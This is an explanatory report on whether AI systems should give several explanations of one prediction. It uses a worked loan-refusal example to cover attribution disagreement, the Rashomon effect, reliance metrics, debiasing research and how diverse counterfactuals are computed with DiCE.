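# Giving several explanations of an AI model's prediction instead of one: effects on trust, hypothesis generation and different users

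## What it means to give several explanations of one prediction

An explanation of an AI model's prediction is information about why the model made the prediction or what would have changed it. Lenders use explanations to justify refusing loans, and doctors may use them to judge whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. AI systems usually show one explanation per prediction. But a prediction nearly always has more than one, and some researchers argue that people should see several. They expect this to help people judge when to trust a model, form more hypotheses and test them better, and find explanations that suit their own knowledge and circumstances.

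"Several explanations" can mean quite different things, however, and some are much less desirable than others. One small example is enough to distinguish them.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model works from two facts about an applicant, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars. It computes

score = income/10 − debt/5

and approves the loan when the score is at least 1. An applicant earns 40 and owes 20. The score is 4 − 4 = 0, so the bank refuses.

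If the applicant had earned 50, the score would have been 5 − 4 = 1 and the bank would have approved. It would also have approved if the applicant had owed 15, for a score of 4 − 3 = 1. Each of these statements is a counterfactual, an explanation that names a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Other counterfactuals combine changes, such as earning 45 and owing 17.5. Counterfactuals also suggest recourse for the applicant, meaning steps a person can take to get a different decision next time.

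A feature attribution answers another question. It scores how much each input feature pushed the prediction up or down, and to do that it needs something to compare the applicant with. Say the average applicant earns 60 and owes 15, for a score of 3. SHAP, a common attribution method, averages the effect of adding a feature over all the combinations of the other features. For a model that is just a weighted sum, as Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, shows, this reduces to the feature's weight times its distance from the average:

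- income: 0.1 × (40 − 60) = −2
- debt: −0.2 × (20 − 15) = −1

The two numbers add up to −3, the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. In this explanation, low income lowered the score twice as much as high debt did.

The bank could also give an example-based explanation, showing past cases instead of arithmetic. It could show an applicant with an income of 41 and a debt of 21 whom it also refused, and one with an income of 50 and a debt of 14 who got the loan. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists example-based and counterfactual explanations, and those based on rules or higher-level concepts, as separate kinds from attribution.

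### Can all the explanations be true at once?

All the statements in the loan example so far are true of the same formula, though they may seem to the applicant to conflict. The counterfactuals make reducing debt seem the shorter route to approval, since a fall of 5 in debt has the same effect as a rise of 10 in income, while the attribution ranks income first. These are consistent because the attribution compares the applicant with the average applicant, while the counterfactuals measure the distance to an approval. The only question about a set like this is which of the true statements to show.

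**Different methods can disagree about one model.** Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, explains the same refusal differently. It adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference point to the applicant. Many implementations of gradient methods use all zeros as the reference, which here means an applicant with no income and no debt. Relative to that reference, income contributes +4 and debt −4. Income now counts in the applicant's favour, although it was the main reason for the refusal under the previous method.

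Both calculations are correct, and both explanations can be true as long as each states its comparison, since the applicant's income is low compared with the average applicant's but high compared with no income. If the bank leaves out the comparisons, as it easily might in a short notice to a customer, it has said that the applicant's income both hurt and helped.

Real methods also disagree because of subtler choices. In the model 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, an example from *GRANITE* (2026), the feature X₄ appears only in the term 2X₄. A method that fills in missing features independently of one another credits X₄ with just that term, while a method that accounts for the correlation between X₃ and X₄ also credits it with an effect that comes through X₃. Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the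 median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation.

In this report, disagreement means that different explanation methods give conflicting accounts of the same prediction by the same model. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations, takes up the view that such disagreement is a source of insight into the model. Sarpong and Commey argue that two methods that differ in their reference point or in how they treat missing features answer different questions, so a disagreement between them reflects those choices and not the model. The loan example supports their argument, because the applicant learns nothing new about how the bank decides from the flip from −2 to +4. The flip could still be useful as a warning that "income was the main reason" is an incomplete explanation.

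Rerun variation looks similar but is a separate case, in which repeating the same training and explanation procedure gives a different explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a refusal from a German credit dataset. The first run of SHAP ranked the amount of credit, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same trained model and applicant ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest, even though the model's confidence in its prediction was high. The rankings differ because exact Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP, take too long to compute for most models, so the software estimates them from random samples. Both lists are estimates of the same values, so where they contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

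Equally accurate models can give different reasons for the same prediction. Suppose the bank had trained a second model on the same records, and it was right as often as the first. This model ignores debt and approves anyone who earns at least 50. It also refuses the applicant, but paying the debt down to 15 would not change its decision.

In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) used the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models with about the same error, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. His example was a regression that picks the best five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and generally many of them produce an error within 1 percent of the lowest. Breiman gave three possible equations of this kind. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and its coefficient is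 −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. The effect also occurs in neural networks. Breiman once trained a small one 100 times from different random starting points, on data with only three dimensions, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. It is the set of all models of a given kind whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it relative to a reference model, which need not be the best:

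R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε }

F is the set of models under consideration, such as all linear models on certain variables. The loss L measures how bad a prediction is, and E[L(f, Z)] is the average loss that model f would have on new cases Z. The analyst chooses the margin ε. If the reference model is wrong on 20 percent of loans and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong on at most 21 percent.

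Thackshanaramana measured how often models that make the same predictions differ in their reasons, using 93,510 pairwise comparisons over 24 datasets. In 35.4 percent of pairs, the SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, and the low correlations came mainly from pairs of different types, such as a tree-based model and a linear one. The figure therefore depends a good deal on which types of model a study pairs.

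Each explanation in such a collection can be true of its own model, but only the explanation of the bank's model applies to the refusal. An applicant who followed all the advice drawn from the other model could be refused again. But a scientist who wants to know why borrowers default, rather than why one program refused a loan, has no particular reason to stay with a single model.

**Arguments for competing answers.** Equally accurate models may also differ in the prediction itself. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) therefore distinguishes conflicting predictions from conflicting explanations. A third model might give weight to ten years of rent paid on time and approve the applicant. A loan officer could then see its reasons next to the reasons for refusal. This is a dissenting explanation, which explains another model's opposite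 prediction and is shown beside the first model's explanation. Evaluative AI is decision support that goes further, giving evidence for and against several possible answers without recommending any.

In this case all the evidence may be true, since the applicant can have both heavy debts and a spotless rent record, but the answers cannot all be right, because the applicant will either repay or not. Explanations of this kind help a person make a decision more than they describe a model, and the person can use them well without learning much about how either model works.

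### Faithful, convincing and diverse

All of this assumes that somebody can check the explanations against the formula. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model works, whether or not it sounds convincing. "The bank refused because of a short credit history" would convince many applicants, but it is false because the model never uses credit history. The risk of being misled is greatest when the explanation is fluent text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports that several studies have found people are often persuaded by a language model's explanation of its own answer even when the answer is wrong.

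Faithfulness is also a legal matter for lenders. In the United States, a creditor that refuses a consumer credit must give the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) interprets both the regulation and the purpose of the law as requiring that those reasons accurately reflect the basis of the decision.

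Checking whether an explanation is faithful is hard for all but the simplest models. One test, sufficiency, keeps only the features the explanation names and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks whether the prediction changes. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a low income or a high debt, and an applicant has both. The explanation "low income" passes the sufficiency test because low income alone leads to a refusal. It fails the comprehensiveness test because the applicant would still be refused for high debt. A third test compares the changes in output that an attribution predicts with the changes that occur. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for any two of these three tests, there are cases in which they rank the same two explanations in opposite order. A claim that every explanation in a set is faithful therefore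 needs to specify the test used.

Diversity is how much the explanations in a set differ from one another, not how many there are. If the applicant is told that an income of 50, 51 or 52 would have been enough, the three counterfactuals describe practically the same option. An income of 50, a debt of 15, or an income of 45 with a debt of 17.5 are three different options. An experiment that compares one explanation with three different ones changes both number and diversity, so its results cannot show which of them mattered. To separate the two, the experiment needs another group that sees three nearly identical explanations.

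Diversity is not good in itself either. Hwang and colleagues score the diversity of two lists of top features from 0 (the same features) to 1 (no shared features). The two runs on the German credit refusal score 1, but all of that diversity came from random sampling.

### Trust and reliance

In the studies discussed below, trust means people's stated confidence in a system, measured by questionnaire, and reliance means how often their decisions follow the system's. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may rely on a system they have little confidence in because they have nothing better.

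Reliance goes wrong in two directions. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. As rates:

- overreliance = wrong predictions that the person follows ÷ all wrong predictions
- underreliance = right predictions that the person rejects ÷ all right predictions

Suppose a loan officer handles 100 applications with a system that is right about 80 of them. Each decision is yes or no, so rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right decision. The numbers below are invented.

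| Officer's behaviour | Right predictions followed (of 80) | Wrong predictions followed (of 20) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 8 | 25% | 40% | 72 |
| Follows more of everything | 68 | 18 | 15% | 90% | 70 |
| Follows more selectively | 72 | 4 | 10% | 20% | 88 |
| Follows always | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 80 |

An officer who came to trust the system more might well move from the top row to the one below it. The officer would then follow 86 predictions instead of 68, and the bank would get two more decisions wrong, yet a questionnaire would record the change as an improvement. Higher trust is a benefit only if the officer trusts the right predictions, and a questionnaire about the system as a whole cannot show which predictions the officer trusts.

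The bottom row can mislead in a different way. An officer who follows all of the AI's advice gets 80 decisions right, more than the 72 at the start, without using any judgement. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to accuracy as a measure, since mere compliance with an accurate system can look like success. Accuracy therefore has to be read alongside both rates.

Studies also measure reliance in different ways, and percentages from two experiments are comparable only when both use the same measure. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten judged reliance from the final decision and the system's advice, as the rates above do. Another ten used measures that start from the person's own first answer, because people and systems sometimes make the same mistake independently. If the officer would have refused a good borrower anyway, and the system also recommends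 refusal, the first method counts this as overreliance even though the system didn't change the decision.

### The three benefits as testable claims

The testable claim about trust is that people who see several explanations follow fewer of the system's wrong predictions than people who see one, without rejecting more of the right ones. Testing it requires measuring both overreliance and underreliance, because a design can reduce one by increasing the other. Trust ratings are not enough. Luyten, Eerlings and colleagues, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Model Multiplicity in Interactive Software Systems*, propose showing users several models as "many simultaneous expert advisors" to correct both too much trust and too little, but they acknowledge that conflicting results can confuse people and erode trust. The paper is a proposal and had no participants, so it does not test which outcome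 occurs.

For hypotheses, the claim is that people who see several explanations come up with more distinct hypotheses, and that a larger share of those hypotheses survive a test on new data or in a new experiment. Both parts are necessary because a set full of rerun variation could easily inspire a long list of ideas, none of which holds up. The claim reflects a hope, carefully stated by Fisher and colleagues, that some of the many well-performing models may depend on a variable to the same degree as the process that produced the data. The Rashomon effect both supports and limits this hope. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains that the effect implies analysts could not determine which model generated the data. Equally accurate models can therefore supply candidates, but their accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another.

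The claim about different users is that a set of explanations serves a mixed group better than any single explanation shown to everyone. One refused loan applicant may be able to pay off 5 of debt but have no prospect of a raise, while another may be about to start a better job. For such applicants, the natural measure is the share who can make at least one of the suggested changes and who then get the loan. For people who need to understand a model rather than change its decision, a study could measure how well they predict what the model will do, separately for experts and beginners. Either kind of study needs a varied group of participants and has to report results by group. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. A single explanation tailored to each person is also a stronger alternative to a set here than it is for the other two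 claims. If the bank knows which applicant can pay off debt and which one is changing jobs, it can give each of them the one explanation that fits.

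## The arguments for several explanations, and the psychology behind them

There are four main arguments for showing people several explanations. The first is that it is more honest about how much we can conclude from the data. The second is that people's circumstances differ, and the third is that they ask different questions. The fourth is that people judge a claim better when they compare it with competing claims. Only the fourth has support from a large body of experiments, most of them from psychology and older than the AI systems at issue.

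### Honesty about what the data settle

The honesty argument starts from the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data about equally well but give different reasons for a prediction. The data then do not establish any one of those reasons, but a person who sees only one will naturally assume that the data establish it. People who give explanations should not leave others more certain than the evidence warrants, so they should show several.

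The first premise is sound for questions about why borrowers default, but it is irrelevant when an applicant asks why they were refused, because that question concerns only the bank's model. Variation between reruns doesn't support the argument either, since the honest response to it is to take more samples or report the error.

Even for questions about the world, honesty may not require giving people several explanations. It may be enough to tell them in a sentence that the data don't settle the question. Suppose the bank's analysts find 100 equally accurate models, and income matters most in 70 of them and debt in the other 30. A credit officer learns more about the uncertainty from those two numbers than from seeing one explanation of each kind, which would suggest that the two are equally likely.

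### Nobody knows what the applicant can change

The argument from circumstances applies to recourse, where a counterfactual helps a refused loan applicant only if they can make the change. The bank's model has figures for income and debt but no information about whether a raise is likely or a relative could help with the debt. Any single suggestion is therefore a guess, and offering several different ones makes it more likely that at least one is feasible.

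Offering several suggestions can help more applicants than offering one, but how much the suggestions differ matters more than how many there are. Suppose each suggestion is feasible for 40 percent of applicants, independently of the others. One suggestion then serves 40 percent of applicants, and three serve 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. But if the three suggestions are incomes of 50, 51 and 52, anyone who can't reach 50 can't reach the others, so the figure stays at 40 percent. Real cases would mostly fall in between, since a household that can't pay off debt often can't raise its income either.

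The bank could instead ask about the applicant's plans. One question might be enough to identify the right suggestion, so the applicant would not have to sort through a list. But the applicant would have to disclose private matters to a lender that has just refused them. A short list seems a reasonable default where asking is impractical.

Each counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays fixed, a problem that a longer list doesn't solve. Suppose the applicant takes a job that pays 50 and borrows 5 for a car to get there. The new score is 50/10 − 25/5 = 0, so the bank refuses again.

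### Different people ask different questions

An explanation answers a question, and people ask different questions about the same prediction. An applicant wants to know what to do next. A developer may want to know whether the model has picked up an error in the records, while a regulator asks whether the reasons are lawful. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes similar differences among research projects, some of which aim at end users' trust, others at debugging and others at accountability. If no single explanation can answer all of these questions, a system needs to give more than one.

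This means that different people should get different explanations, but not that each person should get several. The bank can send the applicant a counterfactual and the regulator an attribution. Afroogh and colleagues themselves want systems built for specific communities of users. Giving everyone several explanations makes more sense when the bank can't tell who is reading, or when one reader has several questions.

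Even then, it may be better to let the reader ask. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's analysis of 34 explanation systems. It sorted explanations into seven categories, from basic surface features up to interaction that adapts to the user. This kind of interaction contributed most to people's understanding, but developers used it least.

### Testing a belief against its rivals

A person with one hypothesis tends to look for evidence that fits it, but the same evidence often fits a rival hypothesis just as well. A loan officer who suspects that an applicant will default may point to a large debt, but a reliable borrower who has just finished an expensive training course would also have one. A record of missed payments would help distinguish the two, and the officer is more likely to look for it with both possibilities in mind. *Selective hypothesis testing* (Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues,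 1998) describes the scientific version of this idea, Platt's "strong inference", in which researchers first generate plausible alternatives and then gather data that distinguish between them.

Comparing rival explanations takes time, however, and often isn't worth it. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues attribute a wide range of errors to testing one hypothesis selectively, but they also conclude that in many contexts this is efficient and leads to satisfactory judgements. If the bank's system is right about 80 of 100 applications, an officer who argues both sides of every case spends most of that effort on cases the system got right.

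In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) turns the reasoning argument into a design for decision support. Miller imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you which decision is right, even when unsure, and then gives reasons for it. Prudence asks what you propose, offers evidence for and against that and any alternative you raise, and never gives an answer. Miller argues that current decision support resembles Bluster, even when it includes explanations. A doctor can learn from a counterfactual why the system did not choose another diagnosis, but not why that diagnosis might be right.

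Miller calls decision support that works like Prudence "evaluative AI". A doctor given an ordinary explanation forms hypotheses about how the AI reached its diagnosis. With evaluative AI, the doctor instead forms hypotheses about which diseases might have caused the patient's symptoms. The doctor settles on a few likely diseases, perhaps with the system's help in narrowing them down, and the system provides evidence for and against each.

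Miller expects this to reduce both overreliance and underreliance, because there is no recommendation to accept or reject. The design also follows a theory that Klein and colleagues built from studies of expert decision makers. The theory holds that people use intuition to pick out a few likely options and then look for evidence on each in turn, and that good decision makers look for evidence both for and against each option.

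When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people at a talk which of the imaginary friends they preferred, all but three chose Prudence. Miller also reports a less encouraging experiment, in which Buçinca and colleagues tried several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as requiring a decision before the advice appeared. Overreliance fell slightly, performance on the task did not change significantly, and participants liked these designs least. People may well like the idea of Prudence more than the work involved. Miller proposes evaluative AI only for medium- or high-stakes decisions that are infrequent enough to leave time for exploring options. The paper includes no experiment on evaluative AI itself, which was tested later.

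### Explaining a claim makes it more believable

The psychological case against single explanations is that explaining something makes it seem more likely. In 1977 Ross and colleagues gave people the case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or joining the Peace Corps. Participants knew the event was hypothetical, but those who explained it thought it more likely to happen. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes this experiment and cites similar results for elections, sporting events and people's predictions about themselves. In one study it cites, the added confidence was still there a week later.

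Koehler reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed that people explain a claim by temporarily assuming it is true and assessing how well it accounts for the evidence. On this account, doing so changes how they see the problem, weigh the evidence and look for further information, in ways that favor the claim over the alternatives. Koehler argues that any task that makes people treat a claim as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

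Reading an AI system's explanation could be such a task. According to Tešić and Hahn, research consistently shows that explaining an event increases confidence in it. If so, a system that explains a wrong prediction may make the error harder to catch.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a remedy in two experiments with 150 participants. In one, which Stafford (2017) describes in *How to overcome bias*, people with strong views for or against the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. Lord and colleagues asked some of them to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror, and others to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its results had come out the other way.

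Wanting to be unbiased was evidently not enough without a method. The people told to be fair were as biased as participants in an earlier experiment without such instructions, and each side thought the evidence supported its own view. Those who considered the opposite did not rate the studies on their own side as better, and their views did not become more extreme.

The other experiment was about how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Lord and colleagues got people to consider the opposite either by explicitly telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. The second method is closer to what an AI system does when it displays a rival explanation.

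*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024), a review of ways to reduce bias, describes considering the opposite or an alternative as a widely successful strategy. It cites studies in which this strategy reduced hindsight bias, overconfidence and anchoring, which is the pull of an initial number on later estimates.

The benefit can be small, though. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports an experiment on rating suppliers. People who started from a high anchor rated cost at 6.21 on average, while those who also considered the opposite rated it at 5.75. Their stated likelihood of using the supplier again was 74 percent and 68 percent, respectively. The service rating did not change significantly.

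### Does the alternative have to be the opposite?

Hirt and Markman suspected that explaining any plausible alternative would reduce bias in people's judgments. In their first study, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. They saw two risky and two cautious answers that each firefighter had given on a test of risk-taking, so the material showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and some explained why they might make worse ones. Others explained two different relationships, one after the other. All the students then rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), where 7 meant none.

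Students who had explained only a positive relationship gave an average rating of 10.12, and those who had explained only a negative one gave 5.87. The six groups that had explained two relationships each averaged between 8.24 and 8.93. It made no difference whether the second relationship was the opposite of the first or "no relationship".

A control group that explained nothing averaged 8.24, so the second explanation only removed the effect of the first. The students' written reasons follow the same pattern. Those who had explained two relationships mentioned 1.58 possible relationships on average, compared with 1.55 in the control group and 1.29 among those who had explained one. In experiments on AI, several explanations could likewise be better than one but no better than none, and only an experiment with a no-explanation group can rule that out.

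The second study tested how different the two explanations had to be. Hirt and Markman gave 548 students a description of two fictional football teams about to play each other. Students who explained why one team might win convincingly then favoured that team. Those who explained both a convincing win and a narrow win by the same team did not, although they still remembered more of the facts in its favour. Hirt and Markman conclude that a second explanation stops people from fixating on the first, so that they imagine further outcomes on their own, and that it does not work by balancing their memory of the evidence. If they are right, a set of explanations may not need to contain opposing answers to be useful.

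The alternative does need to be plausible. In their third study, Hirt and Markman asked 115 people who followed baseball, early in the 1993 season, how likely the Montreal Expos were to win their seven-team division. Most first explained why the Expos might win, and some then explained a win by another team. One of the other teams was the Florida Marlins, who were in their first season and weren't expected to do well.

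| What participants explained | Average estimate that the Expos would win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining a Marlins win made no significant difference. An AI system that adds weak alternatives to its set of explanations may therefore not help its users, and could harm them. In other experiments, adding implausible alternatives often made people think the leading possibility was more likely, apparently because it looked strong by contrast.

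Among participants who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball tended to give lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.41. Experts may therefore have less to gain from a second explanation, because the first one influences them less.

### When people have to think of ten alternatives

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that asking people for more alternatives corrected hindsight bias less well than asking for a few. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once one knows an outcome, to think it was likely all along. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some also learned the outcome, with half of them reading that the British had won and half that the Gurkhas had. Sanna and colleagues then asked for either 2 or 10 thoughts about how the other side could have won.

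| Group | Experiment 1 (56 students) | Experiment 2 (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 45% | 48% |
| Knew the outcome, listed nothing | no such group | 58% |
| Knew the outcome, had to list 2 thoughts | 55% | 54% |
| Knew the outcome, had to list 10 thoughts | 76% | 68% |

The percentages are students' average estimates of the probability of the outcome they had read about. In the first experiment, students estimated the other side's chance of winning, so the table gives 100 minus their answer. Asking for ten thoughts made the actual outcome seem more inevitable. Asking for two did not clearly help, since the difference between 58 and 54 percent in the second experiment was not statistically significant.

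Sanna and colleagues attribute the backfire to difficulty. In the second experiment, students asked for ten thoughts listed fewer than nine on average and rated the task as much harder. They seem to have concluded that there could not be many other outcomes if these were so hard to think of. *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a follow-up by Sanna and Schwarz, supports this account. It asked people for 4 or 12 thoughts about a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election, and again the longer list increased the bias, except when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

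### Alternatives that a computer supplies

In most of these experiments, people had to produce the alternatives themselves. An AI system supplies them, which probably removes the cause of the backfire. A loan officer who reads ten explanations has not struggled to find them, and so has no reason to conclude that alternatives are scarce. A long list could still fail for other reasons, such as tiring the reader.

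The benefit might also disappear when people are given the explanations instead of generating them. If Hirt and Markman are right, people improve because their own effort leads them to imagine further possibilities, and someone who reads a finished list may not look beyond it. They cite some support from a 1994 study by Koehler, in which people who generated their own hypotheses considered more alternatives, and were less overconfident, than people who evaluated hypotheses the experimenter had specified.

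Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, compared writing arguments with reading them, and the result favoured reading. Their participants read a study claiming that risk-takers make better firefighters, and then learned that it was invented. Siebert and Siebert analysed only the 251 of 366 people who still leaned towards its conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average opinion of these 251 had risen from about 4.0 at the start to about 5.3 after the retraction.

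One group then wrote at least three arguments for the opposite view, with one example provided, and ended at 4.78. Another group read three ready-made arguments, was asked to consider them and think of others, and ended at 3.87, close to where it had begun. A control group that filled in an unrelated questionnaire stayed at 5.25. Measured against the control group, reading arguments had about three times the effect of writing them (1.36 against 0.43 standard deviations).

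The result shows that supplied arguments can persuade people, but not that they improve people's judgment. Three good arguments against a correct belief might have moved people just as far. Siebert and Siebert knew which way the invented study had shifted opinions and wrote arguments to shift them back, whereas an AI system has no advance information about which way its user is wrong.

### How people choose between rivals

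People given several explanations also have to choose among them, and they may choose badly. Hirt and Markman note that people often cut short their search for the causes of an event, and Tešić and Hahn list simplicity among the features that make an explanation more believable. An applicant who sees several counterfactuals may settle on "earn 50" because it requires only one change, even if earning 45 and owing 17.5 would have been easier to achieve. A doctor may likewise prefer the diagnosis with the simplest explanation. If so, adding a complicated but correct explanation to the set will not help them much.

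People may judge an explanation by the expertise of its source as well as by its simplicity. *The contributions of explanation simplicity and source expertise to evaluations of disagreeing explanations* (Harsch and Kendeou, 2025) describes three experiments on how these two features affected readers' evaluations of pairs of conflicting explanations. Two explanations from one AI system have the same source, so a user who normally relies on expertise has little except simplicity to go on. If the explanations come from two models, a label such as "91 percent accurate" could lead the user to choose one before considering either.

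These arguments assume that people read the explanations. Miller cites several experiments in which most participants did not engage with them. Those who did tended to think they had understood and became overconfident, in one case even when the explanation contained no useful information. People who skip one explanation are unlikely to study three, so if an experiment shows no benefit from giving several, researchers need to check whether participants read past the first.

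## How sets of different explanations are computed and scored

A list of options helps an applicant only if the options differ. The best-known method for finding varied counterfactuals is DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019). It searches for all the counterfactuals in a set together, because the value of each one depends on what the others offer.

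### How DiCE chooses a set

DiCE starts from random inputs and adjusts them step by step to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = average prediction penalty + λ₁ × average distance from the applicant − λ₂ × det(K)

The prediction penalty pushes each input towards approval. It equals max(0, 1 − r), where r is the model's raw output, so it falls to zero once r reaches 1. The decision flips at r = 0. With a simpler penalty, such as the gap between the model's probability of approval and 100 percent, the search would keep raising the applicant's income well past the level needed for approval.

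The distance term keeps the suggestions close to the applicant's actual situation. For numerical features, DiCE divides each change by the feature's typical spread in the training data and averages the results. Suppose the typical spread is 10 for income and 5 for debt. The refused applicant earns 40 and owes 20, so raising income to 50 gives a distance of (10/10 + 0/5)/2 = 0.5. Lowering debt to 15 also gives 0.5. For categories such as occupation, any change counts as 1, however hard it would be to make.

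The last term rewards diversity. K is a table with one row and one column for each counterfactual, and its entries are

K_ij = 1/(1 + dist(c_i, c_j))

An entry in the table K is 1 when two counterfactuals are identical and falls towards 0 as they become less similar. The determinant, det(K), reduces the table to one number between 0 and 1. For two counterfactuals, it is 1 − K₁₂².

- "Income 50" and "debt 15" differ by 10 in income and 5 in debt, so their distance is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Then K₁₂ = 1/2 and det(K) = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.
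- "Income 50" and "income 51" are at a distance of (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05. Then K₁₂ = 1/1.05, or about 0.95, and det(K) is about 0.09.

Mothilal and colleagues tried different values and chose 0.5 for λ₁ and 1 for λ₂. The comparison of three possible pairs below uses those weights and takes the raw output to be the bank's score minus 1.

| Pair | Average penalty | Average distance | det(K) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
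| Income 50, income 51 | 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.09 | 1.12 |
| Income 50, debt 15 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Income 60, debt 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 | −0.39 |

The diverse pair scores better than the pair of similar incomes, mostly because of det(K). But the third pair scores better than both, even though it requires twice the change the applicant needs for approval. The penalty leaves a safety margin beyond the approval line, and the extra change it requires from the applicant depends on how steeply the model's output rises.

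After the search, an optional step undoes small numerical changes one at a time, as long as the decision still differs from the original. Users can also hold a feature constant or limit its range.

### What the determinant rewards

Adding the mixed option, an income of 45 with a debt of 17.5, to "income 50" and "debt 15" lowers det(K) from 0.75 to 0.31. Under this distance, an extra counterfactual never raises the determinant, so determinants are only useful for comparing sets of the same size. For a set of three, 0.31 is high, since incomes of 50, 51 and 52 give a determinant of about 0.009.

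A more serious problem is that det(K) rewards distance between explanations even when they suggest the same kind of change. "Income 50" and "income 100" score 0.92, while a choice between income and debt scores 0.75. An applicant who can't reach 50 gains nothing from being offered 100, yet the diversity term rewards this extreme suggestion, although the distance term penalises it.

In *The Effect of Diversity in Counterfactual Machine Learning Explanations*, a study with human participants, Tompkins, Singh and Miller use a measure that avoids this. They divide the number of features that only one counterfactual in the set changes by the total number of features that the set changes. The pair of counterfactuals that both change only income scores 0, and the pair in which one changes income and the other changes debt scores 1.

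Neither measure checks whether anyone could make the changes. In one example from Mothilal and colleagues, a model predicts that a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education earns at most $50,000. One of the counterfactuals turns her into a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. This could alert a developer to bias in the model, but it is useless as advice. Mothilal and colleagues expect users to exclude such changes by marking features as fixed, and propose filtering out suggestions that violate known causal relationships.

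DiCE produces diverse counterfactuals, as it was designed to. Mothilal and colleagues tested it on 500 cases from each of four datasets, requesting up to ten counterfactuals per case. Nearly all the counterfactuals were valid, meaning that they were distinct and changed the prediction. On loan data from LendingClub, the numerical features in sets of ten differed up to eleven times as much as in sets from the comparison methods, one of which was DiCE without the det(K) term. However, the more diverse counterfactuals lay further from the original case.

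### Forbidding changes already used

*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) uses a rule instead of a score to make explanations diverse. The method finds the closest counterfactual, forbids the changes it made, and searches again. It works for linear models, such as the bank's weighted sum, and uses integer programming, which finds the best solution that satisfies a list of exact constraints.

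In the loan example, a raise of 10 and a debt reduction of 5 are equally close, so the solver could return either first. Suppose it returns "income 50". The rule then forbids changing income, and the next search returns "debt 15". Forbidding changes to debt as well would leave no solution, so the method drops that constraint. The search returns "debt 15" again, so the method stops and gives the applicant two options. The method could never have offered incomes of 50, 51 and 52, but it also misses the mixed option of income 45 and debt 17.5, which some applicants might find easiest.

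Exact constraints also prevent nonsensical records. In one credit dataset, the "months since most recent delinquency" field holds either a number of months or a code, such as −7 for "condition not met". A search that treats −7 as a quantity could suggest changing it to −6.5. Russell's constraints allow only a number of months or one of the codes.

Mothilal and colleagues compared DiCE with Russell's method on linear models and found that DiCE produced more valid counterfactuals and more diverse sets. On bail data with only five features, Russell's method never found more than four options, which they count as a shortfall. But stopping can be the right result. A method that always returns ten options can't show a person that no other explanation exists, which Russell points out is also valuable to know.

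### Has anything replaced DiCE?

Newer methods mainly try to make the search faster and the suggestions more realistic. *PAR* (2026) points out that DiCE does not explicitly check its suggestions against the distribution of real data.

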